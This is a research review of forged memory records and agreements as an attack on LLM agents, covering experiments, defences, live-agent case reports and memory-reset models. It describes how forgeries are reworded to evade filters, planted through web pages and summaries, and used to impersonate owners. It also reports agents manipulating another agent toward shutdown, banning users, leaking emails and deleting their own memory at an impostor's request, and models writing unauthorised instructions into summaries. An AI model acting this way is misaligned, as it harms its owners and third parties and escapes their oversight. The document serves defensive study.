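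Rahman and Kim's explanation is that a stronger model better understands what a note implies. From a note that somebody has processed a source before, GPT-4o infers that it needn't validate the source again. Llama-3.1-8B often misses this implication and runs the check. If they are right, the smaller model is safer only because it understands less, and the danger will grow as models improve.

The gap between 98% and 44% is far too large to be chance, as each figure comes from 300 trials. But the rest of the table gives the claim little support. Llama followed plain forgeries every time, so it was no better at rejecting them than the other models. With automatic rewording, the attack worked less well on GPT-4o than on the smaller GPT-4o-mini, which is the opposite of what the claim implies.

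Three models are also too few to separate the effect of capability from the effects of their other differences. Llama-3.1-8B is smaller than the other two, but it also comes from a different company and was trained differently. All three models date from 2024, and newer ones have had much more training in using tools and resisting hostile text.

How often an agent acts on a forgery can depend as much on the task as on the model. With plainly worded forgeries, GPT-4o-mini skipped the required step every time in Rahman and Kim's versions of the question-answering and shopping tasks, but only about half the time in Karamchandani and colleagues' versions. The two teams asked their shopping agents to skip different steps, which may explain some of the difference.

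Evidence from newer models is mixed. In *Compaction Laundering*, GPT-5.2 ran the script in 1 of 3 trials with a forged approval, while three versions of the later GPT-5.6 ran it in 2, 3 and 3 of their 3 trials. This fits the claim, but three trials per model are too few to support it. Claude Opus 5, however, refused to summarise the poisoned history in 10 of 18 attempts, and each refusal stopped the attack before any agent could act on it.

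Al-Tawaha and colleagues found the reverse of Rahman and Kim's pattern when they tested agents that could expose passwords by following their own old notes. As the memory grew, such mistakes increased most with Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the three Claude models tested, and least with Opus 4.6, the largest. With GPT-5.4, the rate also varied by harness, reaching 30% on one platform and levelling off at 10% on another. No model on either platform pointed out that the old note was unsafe. These notes were not forged approvals, so the results are only indirect evidence about the claim.

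It is easier to defend the narrower claim that a forgery relying on a hint works only on a model that understands the hint. Better understanding could also help a model notice that a forged approval conflicts with other evidence, as in the summaries that rejected false verification claims. Which effect is larger probably depends on whether such evidence is available.

Being less capable does little to protect an agent. A forgery that works 44% of the time would have about an 82% chance of succeeding at least once in three independent attempts, and an attacker can avoid these failures altogether by stating the false claim plainly.

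## Experiments on defences that check records

Models often act on forged records, so most defences check a record before the agent relies on it. The simplest defences look for signs of forgery in the record itself. Others check who wrote it or whether the event it describes took place. An attacker who writes a record controls its wording and can often fake its author, but would find it much harder to change whether the event took place.

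### Checks on how a record looks

SENTINEL, the filter that Karamchandani and colleagues proposed against their own forged logs, has five layers. The first four screen for suspicious words and untrusted sources, and the forged logs got past all of them. The fifth scores each record on several signs of forgery, such as claiming more past successes than the memory contains. In the medical task, the fifth layer stopped every attack by itself.

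With all five layers of SENTINEL, Karamchandani and colleagues cut attack success in the medical task from 100% to 0% on all three models. Attack success fell from 52% to 6% for the question-answering agent and from 48% to 0% for the shopping agent. SENTINEL also accepted all 326 genuine records they tested.

However, they had written the fifth layer's list of warning phrases by studying their own forgeries. In a preliminary test, they found no significant protection against forgeries reworded to avoid the filter. Rahman and Kim confirmed this with their own copy of the filter. On all three models, reworded forgeries succeeded about as often with the filter as with no defence.

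Their copy also made a third of genuine logs useless, because one of the three styles they tested had the formal tone of an audit report. SENTINEL scored perfectly on 326 records, presumably because few of them were in that style. An honest report of a completed check can use the same words as a forged one, so no list of phrases will separate them.

A-MemGuard compares records with one another. It retrieves several records related to a request, has the model reason from each one separately, and discards any that lead to unusual reasoning. It saves that reasoning as a "lesson" for the model to consult before later actions.

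*A-MemGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that its defence cuts attack success by over 95%. That figure fits the retrieval stage of the paper's medical-records tests, where the rate fell from 100% to about 2% or less. The share of tasks where the attack finally succeeded fell less, from 100% to between 6% and 36%. When false records were planted through ordinary questions, that share fell from about 67% to 23–26%.

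The method relies on most of the related records being genuine, so an attacker can defeat it by planting several false records that support one another. FARMA's forged logs cite one another, and they still succeeded 100% of the time in the medical task against A-MemGuard. Li, Kang and colleagues (2026) found in *SAFE-Mem* that attacks on GPT-4o-mini with A-MemGuard succeeded 36% of the time with three paraphrased copies of a false record and 68% with five. Ahad and colleagues report that the filter also blocked 8 of 10 legitimate compliance documents and missed half of the forged policies.

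Checking a record by comparing it with others seems especially unsuitable for agreements, because many of them are one-offs. The check could reject a genuine first order from a new supplier because it resembles nothing in the agent's memory, and accept a forger's third bill because it looks much like the first two.

Sharma (2026), in *SMSR*, argues that the weakness is general. An attacker with unlimited attempts can always find a fluent, relevant and false text that a fixed filter will accept, so no filter that looks only at content can guarantee safety. (A filter that rejected everything would be an exception, but it would leave the agent with no memory.)

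### Checks on who wrote a record

Sharma's own defence begins with signed records. When the agent saves a record in the normal way, a trusted server computes a short code from the text, the session, the time and a secret key. At retrieval, the harness drops any record without a valid code. Somebody who breaks into the database can add text but can't produce a valid code for it.

Sharma tested signing records in 15 scenarios about company rules, such as how much an employee may spend without approval. The success rate of unsigned forgeries fell from 93–100% to 0%, and the agent answered as many ordinary questions correctly as before. But when an ordinary user of the system planted the false rule through the normal route, the server signed it, and the attack still succeeded 93–100% of the time.

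That second result matters more because many of the attacks described earlier make the agent itself write the false record. Rahman and Kim likewise found that signing gave no protection against a hijacked plugin with permission to write to memory.

To limit the damage from signed forgeries, Sharma adds a vote. The harness retrieves 20 signed records, gives the model a random five of them, and records its answer. It does this five times and returns the majority answer. A single forged record has a 25% chance of being in each random five, and it has to be in at least three of them to win the vote:

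$$\sum_{i=3}^{5}\binom{5}{i}(0.25)^i(0.75)^{5-i}\approx 0.104.$$

The attack succeeded in 8.0% of 450 trials, just under this limit. With three forged records among thirteen, it succeeded 92.7% of the time.

The vote would be a poor way to protect agreements, because the same calculation applies to a genuine record. If only one of the 20 records mentions a promise, there is only about a 10% chance that most of the random selections will include it, so the agent will usually overlook the promise. Sharma measured only a small drop in accuracy on ordinary questions, from 90% to 85%, but that test used a store of ten records, each with an even chance of being selected.

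*MemLineage* (2026) builds on signing by attaching a trust label to each record and linking the agent's own notes to the records they came from. This is meant to stop a false claim from being trusted just because the agent has rewritten it.

### Checks on what happened

Rahman and Kim's defence, Proof-of-Execution Memory, keeps a separate ledger of the safety checks that the agent has actually carried out, and ignores the contents of memory. For example, an agent might have to validate a source of medical data before importing from it.

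1. When the validation runs, the trusted code that ran it adds an entry to the ledger. Neither the model nor its plugins can write there.
2. The entry names the check and the data source. It also contains a code that depends on a secret key and on the previous entry's code, which chains the entries together.
3. Later, the agent finds a note that the source is already validated and proposes to skip the validation. Trusted code verifies the chain and searches the ledger for a validation of that source.
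4. If there is one, the agent may skip the step. Otherwise, the code runs the validation, whatever the note claims.

The code in each entry is

$$m_i = \mathrm{HMAC}_k(a_i \,\|\, x_i \,\|\, s_i \,\|\, m_{i-1}),$$

where $a_i$ is the check, $x_i$ is the data source, $s_i$ is the step number, $m_{i-1}$ is the previous entry's code and $k$ is the secret key. HMAC is a standard way of computing such codes. Anybody who changes an entry without the key makes the chain invalid, and the agent then has to repeat the check.

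Rewording a forged note does not change the ledger. An attacker could get a matching entry only by making the validation run, in which case the agent would not have skipped it.

Rahman and Kim compared the ledger with the other kinds of defence. The table gives their results for GPT-4o, averaged over the medical, question-answering and shopping tasks. The last column shows how often the agent could still rely on a genuine log and avoid repeating a check.

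| Defence | Plain forgeries that worked | Reworded forgeries that worked | Genuine logs the agent could use |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| SENTINEL | 0% | 99% | 67% |
| Search for unusual records | 78% | 85% | 100% |
| Signed records | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Always repeat the check | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Ledger | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The ledger also stopped every attack on the other two models. It raised no false alarms in any of the nine combinations of model and task, meaning that it never made an agent repeat a check that had really taken place. Searching 1,000 entries took about 1.5 milliseconds, compared with 1.2 seconds for a call to the model.

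The perfect score mainly confirms that the program works as designed, because the trusted code overrules the model. Rahman and Kim also attacked the ledger directly, by adding an entry without the key, relying on a validation of a different source, and claiming that the source was exempt. All three attacks failed, but the first two succeeded against a simpler version that only looked for any earlier validation.

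The ledger protects only the decisions that a developer has connected to it, so a forged note can still lead the agent to take other harmful actions. Entries never expire, so a validation from last year still counts even if the data has since changed. A developer who used the ledger for purchases would have to make each confirmation apply to only one order. Otherwise, a user who had approved one delivery of printer paper might appear to have approved them all.

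### Checks on where a claim came from

A ledger works well for steps that trusted code carries out, but a user's approval often exists only as a sentence in a conversation, which the harness may later replace with a summary. *Compaction Laundering* tests a check for this case. While the harness still has the user's original messages, a program checks every statement that the summary attributes to the user. If a statement resembles outside text more closely than it resembles anything the user wrote, the program removes the attribution but keeps the statement.

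*Compaction Laundering* reports that the defence it tested, at the recommended setting, caught 77% of forged instructions and wrongly demoted 2% of 324 genuine claims. A stricter setting caught 82% of the forgeries but demoted 9% of the genuine claims. An earlier version required an exact match with the user's words and demoted 72–100% of the genuine content, because good summaries paraphrase.

The check did much better than a warning in the summarising instructions, which stopped only 13–25% of the forgeries. But the check still let through 23%, which is a lot if the forged instruction approves a payment. Harnesses that keep each speaker's role in a separate field avoid the problem without this check.

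Information-flow control is a more general approach that labels data by origin and restricts how the system may use it. Ahad and colleagues built a version that needs two changes to the code. The first labels every uploaded document as external and stores the label with it. When the harness retrieves a document with that label, the second removes instructions about which data to include in a report.

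The new version blocked 107 of 110 attacks with forged policies (97%). FIDES, an earlier system that keeps its labels only until a session ends, lost them in 101 of the 110 cases, and all 101 of those attacks succeeded. So the main improvement was saving the label. Ahad and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can still phrase an instruction so that the program doesn't recognise it, and that a summary of an external document can be saved with an internal label.

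SAFE-Mem, by Li and colleagues, limits how much a claim can bind the agent based on the claim's source, so it doesn't have to recognise hostile instructions. It gives each claim one of five levels, from least to most binding: description, attribute, preference, rule and permission. If a web page contains the claim that the user has approved a supplier, SAFE-Mem stores it only as a description of the page's contents. The agent can repeat the claim when asked about the page but can't treat it as an approval.

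Li and colleagues tested several defences on the benchmark by Dash and colleagues. The table gives results for GPT-4o-mini. The last column shows how often the agent could later recall something the user had explicitly asked it to remember.

| Defence | Attack success | Recall of what the user asked it to keep |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 49.8% | 79.5% |
| A-MemGuard | 41.0% | 73.5% |
| MemLineage | 45.4% | 81.1% |
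| TMA-NM | 2.4% | 9.6% |
| SAFE-Mem | 6.2% | 85.9% |

TMA-NM withholds everything derived from outside content. This stops nearly all the attacks, but the agent also loses access to most of what its user wanted it to remember, because requests to remember something usually arrive with a document or page. MemLineage does badly on the benchmark partly because it controls sensitive actions, while the benchmark also counts answers. On the newer GPT-5.6-terra, SAFE-Mem cut the attack success rate from 26.7% to 2.6%.

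SAFE-Mem still stored the false claim in 57.6% of attack cases on GPT-4o-mini, but the claim reached the model during the later request in only 2.8%. Li and colleagues also rewrote the attacks to target particular parts of SAFE-Mem's design, for example by signing a document in the user's name. Attack success rose by at most 1.4 percentage points, because nothing an attacker writes in a document can raise the document's level.

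Each claim also has a scope, which is the person it can bind. Scope matters when several people share one memory. In a medical-records test with hostile records from another user, the agent wrote code to look up the wrong patient in 72.4% of cases, but SAFE-Mem blocked all of that code from running. Without the scope check, 44.4% of the attacks succeeded.

Scope is useful for agreements too. A supplier's message that a customer agreed to a price shows only that the supplier claims this. But none of the five levels represents a joint agreement, which needs the consent of both parties. Someone can also persuade a user to tell the agent to remember a false claim, which then carries the user's authority.

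### Training the model to resist

Another option is to change the model instead of the records. Patlan and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen-2.5-14B, on 2,199 cryptocurrency requests with false memories added and 3,000 ordinary requests. Before training, the model followed the false memory in 85.1% of 121 test cases. Afterwards, it did so in two cases (1.7%) and still completed 87.1% of ordinary tasks. Warnings in the model's instructions stopped only about 30% of the attacks.

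These test tasks each took a single step. In *When Your AI Assistant Gets Gaslit*, a Princeton article about this research, d'Oleire Uquillas says it is unclear whether the result will hold in more complex situations. The results also don't show how the trained model treats genuine agreements. A model could score well by always putting the current request ahead of its memory, but it would then disregard genuine agreements as readily as forged ones.

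### An agreement with two signatures

Suppose an agent buys supplies for a café. It arranges to buy 20 sacks of coffee at 50 each, with 1,000 due on delivery. The agent drafts a document that lists both parties' names, the goods, the price, the supplier's bank account and a unique order number. The café's owner reads the document and signs it with a key that the agent can't use. The supplier signs the same document with its own key.

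The harness saves the signed document in a store that the model can read but not change. The agent's editable memory contains only the order number.

Sharma's codes would not work here, because the same secret key both creates and verifies them. If the café and the supplier shared a key, either could forge the other's code. With public-key signatures, each party signs with a private key and anyone can verify the signature with the matching public key.

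When the bill arrives, ordinary code verifies both signatures and compares the bill with the agreed price and bank account. It then confirms with the stockroom that the coffee arrived and checks a protected log for any earlier payment for that order. If every check passes, it pays the 1,000 and logs the payment.

An attacker who inserts a record of an unpaid bill for 200 gets nothing, because no signed order supports it. Changing the price from 50 to 99 makes both signatures invalid. If the attacker deletes the agent's note, the signed order survives, and the supplier has a copy.

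A chain of codes reveals a missing entry in the middle of a log, but if somebody removes the latest entry, the rest of the chain is still valid. In Rahman and Kim's system, that would only make the agent repeat a check, but with the payment log, the café would pay for its coffee twice. The harness should therefore keep a copy of the payment log's latest code somewhere else, or check the café's bank statement.

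Even with these measures, a signature proves only that somebody used the key. If the harness signed whatever the model submitted, a hostile web page could lead to a validly signed order that the owner never wanted. Asking the owner for approval first helps only if the owner sees the real terms. d'Oleire Uquillas describes agents that requested permission to make a payment after filling in the attacker's address. The confirmation screen should therefore show the document itself, not the model's description of it.

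A signature also doesn't prove that a statement is true. The supplier could sign a delivery note for coffee it never sent, so the code checks with the stockroom.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, applies a similar idea to shopping. Users sign "mandates", which record what they have authorised an agent to buy. A user who is present can sign for an exact basket and price, while one who wants the agent to buy something later can sign a set of conditions. Signing only conditions leaves more room for attack, because a forged memory could steer the agent to a worse product or a dishonest seller that still meets them.

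### What remains exposed

A thief with the owner's key can sign new orders if they also have the supplier's key. A dishonest supplier already has that key, but an outsider would need to obtain it. In Sharma's system, replacing a stolen key makes every older record invalid, so the agent loses its genuine agreements along with any forgeries. The café could ask each supplier to sign its open orders again, but that would take time.

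Many promises have no signature. If the café's agent tells a customer that it will hold a table until eight, nobody will want to exchange signed documents. A spending cap like the one described earlier could cover such promises, but it should limit the total as well as each promise, or a forger could invent many small ones.

Demanding proof can also do more harm than forgery, as in the earlier illustration of a check that rejected a fifth of the genuine records. An attacker could destroy the signed copies so that the agent stopped paying its real suppliers. When proof is missing, the agent should therefore contact the other party before refusing to pay, using an address from outside its editable memory. An honest supplier can send its own signed copy, which the agent can verify even if it has lost every record of the order.

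## Case reports from live agents and commercial products

Most of the attacks described so far took place in prepared tests. Researchers and companies have also reported attacks on agents that ran continuously among real people, and on products that anyone can use. These reports show that outsiders can change an agent's records and that the agent may then act on the changed records. They don't show how often this happens, because nobody counted the times it could have happened but didn't.

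The case closest to a forged agreement comes from a two-week study in February 2026. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) describe how twenty researchers tried to make six agents misbehave. The agents, which ran on OpenClaw, each had a virtual machine and an email account, and they shared Discord servers with people and other agents.

### The constitution

Ash, the agent in this case, ran on Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Its owner was a researcher called Chris. Ash could edit the file that held its long-term memory and the files that held its instructions.

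Negev, a researcher with no authority over Ash, suggested that the two of them write a constitution, a set of rules for how Ash would manage the Discord server. Ash agreed and saved a link to the document in its memory, but the document was on a GitHub page that Negev could still edit. Negev later added "holidays", days on which the constitution required Ash to behave in a particular way, and asked Ash to read the constitution and follow it.

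On one holiday, Ash had to try to manipulate other agents into shutting down. On another, it had to talk to different users in different styles, such as pirate jargon. On a third, agents could talk only to humans, and humans only to agents, and Ash could send professional emails on request without asking permission.

Ash refused about half the time. Negev then reworded the holiday, sometimes using the reasons Ash had given, and asked again. Ash eventually complied in every case. The label on one of Ash's session logs mentions six manipulative emails to another agent, Flux. Shapira and colleagues describe the emails as an attempt to make Flux shut down, but don't report that it did.

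Negev also added a table of banned members to the constitution, with alleged reasons such as violence or privacy violations. When Negev asked Ash to enforce the bans as the server's owner, Ash removed several people, including Natalie Shapira, the study's first author. Ash also sent the link to another agent, Jarvis, and explained the constitution's purpose, although Negev hadn't asked it to and the document contained no instruction to do so.

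In the first version of the report, dated 23 February 2026, Shapira and colleagues did not mention the refusals and wrote that Ash "readily complied". The later version is probably more accurate, because the team compared the paper with the agents' logs when building the study's website. But "about half the time" can't be used as a success rate elsewhere, because Shapira and colleagues don't give the number of attempts and Negev could keep trying until a wording worked.

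### A real agreement with altered terms

Most of the attacks in earlier sections insert a record of something that never happened. Ash, however, had agreed to the constitution, and the entry in its memory was true. Negev changed the terms by editing a document that the entry only pointed to, which left Ash's memory unchanged.

A check on the memory entry would have found nothing wrong. Ash had written it, nobody had changed it since, and any signature on it would still have been valid. Checking the other party's identity would not have revealed the change either, because Negev was the person Ash had made the agreement with. The only way to detect the change was to compare the current document with the one Ash had agreed to, and Ash had saved only the link.

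Saving either the full text or a short code computed from it would have made that comparison possible, since any edit to the text would change the code. Ordinary software in the harness could then have refused to treat the new version as part of the agreement.

Ash refused about half the time after reading what the new rules required, so the model's judgement made some difference. The study's website therefore seems to go too far in calling an agent's trust in a page that a user controls an architectural problem that no amount of model capability will fix. But Negev could try again after each refusal, and a program that compared the two texts would have given the same answer every time.

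People expect constitutions to change. If Ash had agreed that Negev could amend the document alone, the holidays were valid under the agreement, and Ash's mistake was to accept such open-ended terms. Either way, Negev had no right to decide who could stay on the server, so detecting the edits would not have been enough. Ash also needed Chris's approval for the original constitution and each change to it.

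The table of banned members was a slightly different kind of forgery. The agreement was genuine, but the table listed bans that nobody with authority had imposed. Chris may have accidentally made this attack easier several days earlier, when another researcher was pressing Ash to leave. Chris told Ash that the server was its own and that it should kick out anyone who wanted Ash gone. That permission was genuine but narrow. Shapira and colleagues don't connect it with the bans, and Ash may have had no record of it by the time of the attack.

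### Whether the agreement made the difference

It's hard to tell how much Ash's earlier agreement contributed, because nobody asked Ash to do the same things without a constitution. Ash might well have used pirate jargon for anybody who asked, since the agents in the study complied with most requests from people other than their owners, as long as the requests didn't look harmful. Ash gave one such person a list of 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with him.

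The emails to Flux are better evidence, because Ash refused several openly hostile requests from other researchers. Shapira and colleagues think a holiday aroused less suspicion than a plain rule would have. That's plausible, but they didn't test the same request in both forms.

Ash was also bad at keeping promises. A researcher called Alex was upset that Ash had published Alex's name without permission, and demanded one concession after another. Ash announced more than a dozen times that it had finished responding, but answered whenever somebody new spoke to it. It spent over an hour committing itself to leave the server, then dropped the commitment as soon as Chris told it to stay. (Chris was its owner, so Ash was probably right to listen.)

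Ash seems to have followed the constitution because Negev was in the conversation asking it to, which is a simpler explanation than loyalty to its word. All the reported holiday behaviour came after a reminder from Negev, which also ensured that Ash read the altered text. The constitution may have worked mainly by making Negev's requests look legitimate. That would still be useful to an attacker, but it is a weaker effect than the theory allows for, since a fully resolute agent would carry out the altered terms without anyone pressing it.

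### The impostor

At about the same time, another attacker, also one of the researchers, gained control of Ash by pretending to be Chris. After Ash refused repeated requests for private information about other users, the attacker changed their Discord display name to "Chris" and tried again in the same channel. Ash noticed that the account's ID number, which stays the same when the name changes, was not Chris's and refused again.

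The researcher next opened a new private channel under the false name. There, Ash had no access to the earlier conversation or its own suspicions. It accepted the impostor as its owner and began preparing to shut down its system. On the impostor's instructions, it deleted the files that held its memory, tool settings, character and records of dealings with people. It also took a new name and reassigned administrative access.

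The logs suggest that Ash replaced at least some of the files that Shapira and colleagues describe as "deleted". *How Three Bots Built Their Inner Lives* (2026), the project's analysis of the agents' files, shows that Ash rewrote its whole memory file twice during the attack, ten minutes apart. After the second rewrite, the agent was called Amber and the attacker still controlled its memory. Ash got its old name back in a later session, but the logs show no full rewrite of the memory file then, so it's unclear how much of its earlier memory it recovered.

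Falsifying an agent's records can do more damage than erasing them. An agent with no records has lost its plans and promises but may still ask who its owner is, while one whose records name a false owner will treat that person's later instructions as legitimate.

Alex had earlier asked Ash to delete the same memory file, without pretending to be anyone else. Ash removed the researchers' names from it and at first offered to delete the whole file, but then refused, calling the demand disproportionate. It still refused when another agent argued that losing its memory would not end its identity. A false display name got the file deleted where an hour or more of pressure had failed, but one case of each is weak evidence about which works better in general.

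Ash had the information it needed to detect the impostor, but only in the other channel. Shapira and colleagues suggest putting the owner's permanent user ID in the agent's instructions, so that the agent can check it in every channel. The ID would be safer in a file that Ash couldn't edit, because otherwise anyone who persuaded Ash to rewrite its instructions could also change the ID. Better still, the harness could check the ID and block any request from another account to delete the memory.

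### Attempts that failed

Some of the attacks failed, including one attempt to alter a genuine record. Jarvis, another agent running on Kimi K2.5, managed email for its owner, a character the researchers had invented. A researcher named Aditya had already persuaded it to reveal emails that contained the owner's bank account number. He then claimed that the number was wrong and asked Jarvis to correct it in the stored email files. Jarvis had access to these files but repeatedly refused to edit them. If it had agreed, anyone who later used the account number in those emails could have paid the wrong person.

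Ash also withstood more than a dozen attempts by a researcher called Sam. In one, Sam tried to get it to publish a false system notice that would have made other agents give away their identifiers. Sam claimed special authority in several ways, but Ash treated each claim as ordinary text. Ash also refused Shapira's request to send an email with a forged sender address, even after she explained that it was a harmless exercise.

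A researcher called Gabriele emailed Doug and Mira, two agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from his own address and claimed to be their owner, Andy. He wrote that an impostor had taken over Andy's accounts and that the agents should stop listening to the impostor. Both agents refused, then asked for confirmation through Andy's Discord account and accepted the reply as proof.

Doug and Mira reached the right answer by a bad method, because someone who had stolen the account would have given the same reply. The café agent's rule of using a contact address from a separate source would have avoided this problem. Doug and Mira also rejected every other kind of proof that Gabriele offered, so if Andy really had lost his accounts, he could not have convinced them.

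In another case involving Doug and Mira, an agent made a genuine commitment but apparently kept no lasting record of it. Shapira asked each agent to move a file. Doug refused and Mira complied. When the two agents discussed the requests, Doug warned that they looked like an attempt to probe their systems, and Mira said it would refuse such requests in future. The researchers found no lasting record of this policy in Mira's memory files. Mira might therefore have complied again in its next session, even though no attacker had deleted anything.

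The failed attacks are limited evidence that agents are safe. Several researchers tried and failed to impersonate Ash's owner before one succeeded, and the team did not document every unsuccessful attempt. The successful attacks don't show how often such attacks work, because Shapira and colleagues were looking for examples of agents failing and did not try to estimate how common those failures were.

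Their set-up was also unusually exposed. The agents had unrestricted access to their machines' command lines, and strangers could talk to them directly. OpenClaw's own security recommendations advise against letting strangers talk to its agents, because the agents are not meant to serve several users. Ash appears in eight of the sixteen cases, so the researchers tested it more than any other agent, which may partly explain why it looks especially vulnerable.

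### Demonstrations on commercial products

Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* describes an early attack on a widely used consumer product. In 2024, a hostile web page or document could make ChatGPT's Mac app save a false memory containing an instruction to send the attacker everything the user typed and everything ChatGPT replied. Because ChatGPT consulted its memory in every new conversation, the leak continued after the user closed the page or document.

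The blogger told OpenAI in May 2024 that outsiders could plant false memories. OpenAI closed the report, classifying the problem as a model safety issue, not a security issue. In June the blogger sent a complete demonstration of the data theft, and OpenAI released a fix in September.

The fix blocked the route by which the data left the app, but web pages could still plant memories, and Embrace The Red advised users to review their stored memories regularly. An attack using a forged agreement would not have needed the blocked route. If an agent has permission to make payments, an attacker can plant a false promise to pay and wait for the agent to send the money in the normal way.

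Unit 42's *When AI Remembers Too Much* (October 2025) describes a similar attack on a travel assistant that could book trips and read websites. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, built the assistant with Amazon Bedrock Agents, a service companies use to make their own agents. The assistant ran on Amazon's Nova Premier model.

In the demonstration, the attacker tricked a user into giving the assistant a link to a page with hidden text. The assistant answered the user's question normally, but when the session ended, the model that summarised it included the attacker's instructions in the summary. In later sessions, the assistant followed those instructions and secretly sent the user's conversation history to the attacker.

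Bedrock Agents add the stored summary to the agent's system instructions, the part of the input where a developer normally sets the rules, so text from a stranger's web page ended up in a more trusted position than the user's own messages. A developer can have the service keep these memories for up to 365 days, so a forged approval could remain after everyone has forgotten the session it supposedly came from.

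The researchers had left Amazon's optional protections, called Guardrails, turned off. Unit 42 attributes the attack to the general problem of prompt injection, not to a flaw in Amazon's platform. Amazon replied that customers could easily reduce the risk by turning on the Guardrails policy against prompt attacks. The demonstration doesn't show how well those protections would have worked. Each user also had a separate memory, so the attack could affect only the person who had supplied the link.

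Unit 42 later examined a different route of attack in AgentCore, another Amazon service for building agents. Amazon's starter toolkit can create an agent's permissions automatically, and the researchers found that these default permissions posed a significant security risk, including access to other agents' data. Giving each agent a separate memory offers little protection if one compromised agent can open the other agents' memories.

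### Companies that plant recommendations

Security researchers carried out these demonstrations, but Microsoft (2026) reported in February that ordinary companies were attempting something similar to promote their products. The companies had hidden instructions behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on web pages. Clicking such a button opens an AI assistant with a request for a summary and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first. Microsoft calls this AI Recommendation Poisoning.

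Microsoft found more than 50 different prompts of this kind, from 31 companies in 14 industries, and noted that free tools for creating them were available. This is the best evidence here that people outside research try to plant false memories. The companies had an obvious commercial motive and didn't need to break into any system.

The figures count attempts, not how many readers clicked, how many assistants saved the instruction, or how many purchases changed as a result. In laboratory tests, the share of attempts that got an instruction saved to memory ranged from a few per cent to nearly all, so most of these attempts may not have succeeded.

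A planted recommendation is a false preference rather than a forged agreement, but the same method could in principle plant a claim that the user had approved a supplier or accepted a price. The instruction is part of the link, so it may reach the assistant as though the user had typed it. A defence that gives the user's own words special authority, such as SAFE-Mem, would then need a way to recognise that the words came from the button.

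### Money lost to forged agreements

None of these reports describes a confirmed theft that relied on a forged agreement. In the constitution case, the harm was that several researchers lost access to a chat server. The attacks on ChatGPT and Bedrock were demonstrations that targeted private conversations, not money. Patlan and colleagues used a false memory to obtain a cryptocurrency transfer, but on a test network. There is therefore no basis yet for estimating how much harm such forgeries do in practice.

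The lack of confirmed cases doesn't show that nobody has tried. If an agent paid a forged bill, its owner would see an ordinary payment and a note that appeared to explain it. An owner who realised the payment was wrong might blame the model, as in the "misattribution gap" that Ahad and colleagues describe, and never examine the note. In the constitution case, by contrast, the attacker was on the research team and could explain exactly what had happened.

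To investigate, a business would need old copies of the agent's memory and of every document the memory linked to. Ash's memory file alone would not have shown that Negev had changed the constitution, because the link in the file stayed the same.

OpenAI disclosed in September 2026 that models in training had written unauthorised instructions into their own summaries. An investigator who proved that an approval in an agent's notes was false would therefore still have to work out whether a thief or the agent itself had written it.

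## Models and tests of recovery by resetting memory

If an owner suspects that an agent's memory contains a forged record but can't find it, they can wipe the whole memory. They can also wipe it on a schedule to remove any forgeries that nobody has noticed. Either way, the agent also loses its records of genuine agreements, so the owner has to weigh that loss against the harm a hidden forgery could do.

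### How often to wipe

*FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013) introduces a game that helps with this decision. An attacker and a defender compete for control of something, such as a computer or a password. Each can pay to press a button that gives them control. Neither player can see the other's presses, and a player finds out who was in control only by pressing. Each player's score is the share of time it spends in control, minus its average spending on presses.

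The attacker takes control of an agent by planting a forged record, and the defender takes it back by wiping the memory. Suppose control is worth 100 a day to either side. An attack costs 400, the value of four days in control. A wipe loses the defender 100, because the agent loses five open agreements worth 20 each.

The owner wipes every $T$ days, starting at a random time, and the attacker knows nothing about the timing. An attack is then equally likely to fall anywhere between two wipes, so the attacker stays in control for half the interval on average. If $k$ is the cost of an attack, measured in days of control, attacking loses money when

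$$\frac{T}{2} < k, \quad\text{that is,}\quad T < 2k.$$

With $k$ at 4, the owner has to wipe the memory slightly more often than once every eight days. Wiping this often loses 100 out of every 800, or 12.5% of the agent's value. The result doesn't depend on how the attacker spaces its attacks, because the expected gain from any single attack is at most half the interval.

An attacker who knows when each wipe happens can attack right after it and stay in control for all $T$ days. Attacking then loses money only if $T$ is below $k$. The owner has to wipe more than once every four days, at a cost of 25%.

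In the game, this better-informed attacker learns the time of the last wipe whenever it attacks, so it can predict a regular schedule. An attacker who can chat with the agent might learn the time more easily by asking about an earlier conversation. The four-day interval is therefore safer, since the eight-day one works only while the timing stays secret.

A partly random schedule does better against an attacker who can learn about wipes only by attacking. In simulations with the same ratio of costs, the best schedule that van Dijk and colleagues found was equivalent to waiting 4.8 days after each wipe and then a random time averaging about 2.2 days. Attacking brought no net gain, and the defender lost only 14.2% of the value. But an attacker who could see every wipe for free could attack immediately after each one and be sure of 4.8 days in control, while each attack cost the equivalent of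 only four.

All these schedules depend on attacks being expensive. Many of the attacks in earlier sections needed only an email or a web page, and one page can reach many agents. When an attack costs less than about 54% of the cost of a wipe, the defender's best policy in the game is no longer to drive the attacker away, at least if the attacker knows how often the defender wipes. If an attack costs 10 and a wipe costs 100, an owner who wipes at regular intervals can keep only about 1% of the agent's value.

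Other defences can make wiping practical again. The game assumes that every attack works. If a filter stops 90% of attacks, an attack with a price of 40 costs the attacker 400 per success. The owner can then wipe a tenth as often, every eight days, and still deter the attacker.

### What a wipe cannot undo

FlipIt measures harm by how long the attacker is in control. Van Dijk and colleagues apply it to attackers who want lasting control, not those on a one-time mission, but someone who forges an agreement may need to be paid only once.

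Suppose a forged bill for 2,000 costs 400 to plant, and the agent pays its bills once a day. If the owner wipes the agent's memory every eight days, a wipe comes before the next payment in only about one attack in 16. To make the attack unprofitable, a wipe would have to come first more than 80% of the time, so the owner would have to wipe about every ten hours. That would cost 250 a day, more than the 100 a day the agent is worth. The owner could instead wipe just before each round of payments, but then the agent would never pay its genuine bills.

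For this kind of loss, a spending cap works better than wiping memory. If planting a record costs 400, an attacker loses money under the earlier cap of 50 per unchecked record, unless a single attack can plant many records.

A wipe may also be incomplete. *FlipLeakage*, by Farhang and Grossklags, extends the game to resets that leave the attacker with a fraction $\alpha$ of its control, where 0 means a perfect reset and 1 means the reset has no effect. The attacker sees each reset, starts again immediately and profits from partial control on the way to full control. The defender cannot recover information that has already leaked.

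If control grows steadily and takes four days to complete, an attacker who keeps half of it after a reset regains full control in two days. In numerical examples, Farhang and Grossklags find that the defender should reset more often when the attacker works faster and less often when resets are expensive.

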